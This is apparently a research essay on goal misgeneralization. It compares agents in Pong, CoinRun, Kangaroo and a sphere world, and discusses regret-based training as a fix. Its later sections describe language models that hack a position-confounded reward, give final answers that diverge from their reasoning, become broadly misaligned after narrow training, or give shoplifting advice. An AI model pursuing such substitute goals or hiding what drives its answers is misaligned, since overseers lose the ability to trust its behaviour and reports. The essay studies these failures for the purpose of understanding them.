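Shah and colleagues apply the word "goal" broadly. One of their examples is an image classifier that another team trained on pictures of wolves and huskies, where every picture of a wolf contained snow. The classifier labelled any animal in snow as a wolf, which they interpret as the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. By that standard, following the opponent counts as a misgeneralized goal, but so does almost any shortcut that works consistently. Calling the Pong failure goal misgeneralization therefore adds little to calling it a shortcut.

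NoEnemy cannot support the claim even under this generous standard. It hides the opponent, so an agent whose goal is to stay level with the opponent has nothing to follow. A collapse to random play looks more like a capability failure, whatever the agent's goal was.

#### An agent that follows a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe a closer parallel to Pong than CoinRun is. An agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, it often has a partner bot that knows the order, so following the bot is a good way to find the right spheres.

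The researchers replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and scored far below a random policy, though it still steered capably around obstacles. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues classify following the anti-expert as goal misgeneralization and getting stuck as a capability failure.

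The opponent in Pong plays a similar role to the partner bot, since both are reliable guides in training but misleading in the test. Both agents also receive the information they would need to correct themselves, since the sphere agent's input includes its past rewards and the Pong agent can see the ball.

The comparison also shows how flexible the label is, because the sphere agent's behaviour fits two descriptions. Shah and colleagues treat following the partner as the agent's goal, but someone could say that it still seeks the correct spheres and wrongly relies on its partner to find them. The case for a wrong goal is still stronger there than in Pong, because the sphere agent keeps following the anti-expert even though its input shows that it is losing reward by doing so.

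### The argument for a bad estimate

"Win points" is a better description of what the Pong agent achieves than "stay level with the opponent", although the agent uses the opponent's height as one of its cues. To win, it must often hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, which it would rarely do if it only lined up the centres of the two paddles. Even if the agent keeps a fixed offset from the opponent, that offset makes most sense as a way to win points.

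Kohler and colleagues' program also fits this account better, because it stops using the opponent's vertical position when the ball comes close. An agent pursuing the opponent would have no reason to stop then.

CoinRun is easier to classify than Pong because the agent's skill is separate from its destination. Jumping over a saw is useful wherever the agent is going, so an agent that goes to the wrong place can still show that it has the skill. In Pong, the main skill is moving the paddle to where the ball will arrive. An agent that does this badly fails at both the skill and the goal, so there is little independent evidence that it is still playing competently.

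The formal definition does not settle whether the Pong agent has learned the wrong objective. If a researcher included "stay level with the opponent" among the possible rewards, it would explain the agent's movements well. But a simple device that moves the paddle up whenever the opponent is above it would also explain them well. Which explanation was favored would depend on the weights given to rewards and devices, which Langosco and colleagues say are hard to choose.

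Blüml and colleagues test agents on easier games to rule out poor adaptation as the cause of a lower score. Even where the test does so, it does not show that a competent agent is pursuing a different goal, because an agent that estimates the ball's position badly would also fail on the easier game.

### What would decide the question

Recording the paddle and ball heights for each shot on LazyEnemy would help show whether the agent has learned the wrong objective. JAXtari's randomly moving opponent would provide a better test, because an agent can match a frozen opponent's height by standing still in the right place but has to follow a moving one. If the agent tracked the moving opponent closely, its behaviour would meet the requirement that it perform a non-trivial task almost perfectly. If its paddle followed neither the opponent nor the ball, the failure would be a loss of competence.

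No one appears to have published a measurement of how closely a trained Pong agent follows the opponent. The SCoBot paper reports a correlation between the opponent and the ball, and the Darmstadt papers mainly report scores for the modified games.

Close tracking would confirm that the agent follows the opponent, but it would still not show why. An agent that estimates the ball's height entirely from the opponent would make the same movements as one whose goal is to match the opponent. Three further tests could help to separate them:

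- Hiding the ball in standard Pong would be the equivalent of making the coin invisible in CoinRun. An agent that ignores the ball should play as well as before.
- While the ball travels away from the agent, matching the opponent does not help it hit anything. An agent that kept matching the opponent then would fit the description of a substitute goal better than one that did so only for approaching balls.
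- A researcher could train a small separate model to read the ball's height from the agent's internal activity. If the height could be read accurately on LazyEnemy while the paddle still went to the opponent, poor perception of the ball would be an unlikely cause.

None of these tests would be conclusive alone. For example, tracking the opponent while the ball is moving away could be a harmless habit, and a network may encode the ball's height without using it to choose actions.

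Whether the Pong agent has learned the wrong objective could affect how to repair it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a separate model of reward. If the reward model is wrong, a better model of the environment helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, a clearer view of the ball should help a Pong agent that needed a better estimate of it, but an agent that aimed to match the opponent might only do so more precisely.

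Object masks and pre-trained networks improved scores on LazyEnemy, perhaps by making information about the ball easier to use. This slightly favours the explanation based on bad estimates. But those agents learned their policies from the new inputs, so they might have learned a different goal. A better test would be to give a clearer view of the ball to an agent that had already learned the shortcut.

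### CoinRun, Pong and Kangaroo compared

| | CoinRun | Pong | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | the coin moved from the end of the level to a random place | the opponent stopped following the ball towards the agent | the monkeys and coconuts disappeared |
| What competence survived | running, jumping and avoiding obstacles | paddle control, possibly including accurate tracking of the opponent | none that the scores show |
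| Was the reward at fault? | no | no | partly, because fighting could earn more than rescuing the joey |
| Best-supported description | goal misgeneralization | a shortcut, with the agent's goal unclear | a misspecified reward and poor exploration |

Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. Unwanted behaviour scores highly when the reward is misspecified and poorly when the goal has misgeneralized. Kangaroo agents that fight earn many points in the original game, so their behaviour fits the description of misspecification.

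*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. A Kangaroo agent could learn from a flawed reward and then pursue a different goal in a new version of the game. The agent's score of about 0 with the monkeys removed is not evidence of this, because it had nothing left to punch.

### Why the amount of variety matters less than its kind

Both accounts of the Pong agent imply that reward cannot separate two rules that choose the same actions throughout training, whether the rules differ in their goal or in the cue they use. Training on many levels does not help if the two rules agree on all of them. In CoinRun, agents trained on 100,000 levels learned to handle new obstacles, but every level had its coin at the right end.

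Slightly varying the coin's position during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find it throughout the level.

This is encouraging for Pong, where an opponent that behaves unusually in only a few rallies might be enough to weaken the shortcut. In the made-up lamp game, an agent that follows a lamp that is wrong 2% of the time loses only 0.04 points per drop. The CoinRun result suggests that a learner can sometimes respond to such a small difference. However, Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze, where agents learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. When the researchers scattered the cheese around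 that corner, agents still used the corner as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large area.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent, and proposes another training objective. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average reward, so a nearly optimal agent can ignore a problem that seldom occurs. The alternative is based on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the score that the agent gets:

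$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = V^{*}(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\ell$ is a level of the game, $V^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected score and $V^{*}$ is the best achievable score. The agent learns to minimise its largest regret over all levels. Suppose again that the lamp is wrong in 2% of drops. An agent that follows the lamp loses only 0.04 on average, but when the lamp is wrong, the agent gets −1 instead of +1, a regret of 2. Training on the largest regret therefore penalises following the lamp heavily, however rare these drops are.

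The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible for agents that approximately maximise average return, but not for agents that minimise the largest regret. In experiments with generated grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels still led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find a policy that minimised the largest regret. Regret-based training needs levels in which the misleading cue fails. If the Pong opponent follows the ball in every available level, an agent that follows the opponent has almost no regret to reduce.

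A test can reveal a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. Sticky actions, new colours and random starts all leave the opponent's movement correlated with the ball's, so an agent could pass all these tests and still fail on LazyEnemy.

### How far the lesson holds beyond games

Language models have shown the same pattern in controlled experiments. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6. The examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first". Gopher followed the second rule, although the prompt also included evidence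 against it, an instruction that the computer should answer once it knew all the values.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) is closer to the Pong case because it involves training as well as prompting. A language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose by position. The paper compares this with CoinRun, since A really was the correct answer to every training question. It also reports that the model's behaviour changed on kinds of data outside this training.

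This confirms that a correct training signal can teach a language model the wrong rule, but the model is as hard to classify as the Pong agent. It may have learned the goal of choosing A, or it may be using position as evidence of which answer is correct.

Written reasoning is another source of evidence, but a Pong agent doesn't produce any. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young, who gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its final answer did not.

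*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralization to emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow data, such as harmful advice on one subject, makes a language model behave badly on many others. The training data fit both "give harmful advice on this subject" and "be harmful in general", so they do not determine how broadly the model will apply what it learns. The resemblance is only partial, because the training examples are themselves bad, whereas the reward in Pong and CoinRun is sound.

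It can also be hard to tell whether the training signal was correct. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative even when the answer is harmful. They add that the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred such an answer. In that case, the training signal would be at fault, as it partly is in Kangaroo.

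It is still uncertain how often goals misgeneralize outside such demonstrations. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. They call for estimates of how many of the features that stay fixed during training cause misgeneralization when they later change. Pong is useful here because its misleading correlation was part of a commercial game that nobody had designed as a test.

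*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines on more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. This is much broader evidence than one game can provide, but it comes from reinforcement learning agents in test environments rather than systems in everyday use.

We also lack evidence on whether closer supervision would catch a wrong goal in a language model that carries out long tasks. One approach is to score each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such systems, reports that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where a supervisor can check each step separately, and does not show that the method detects wrong goals in long tasks.
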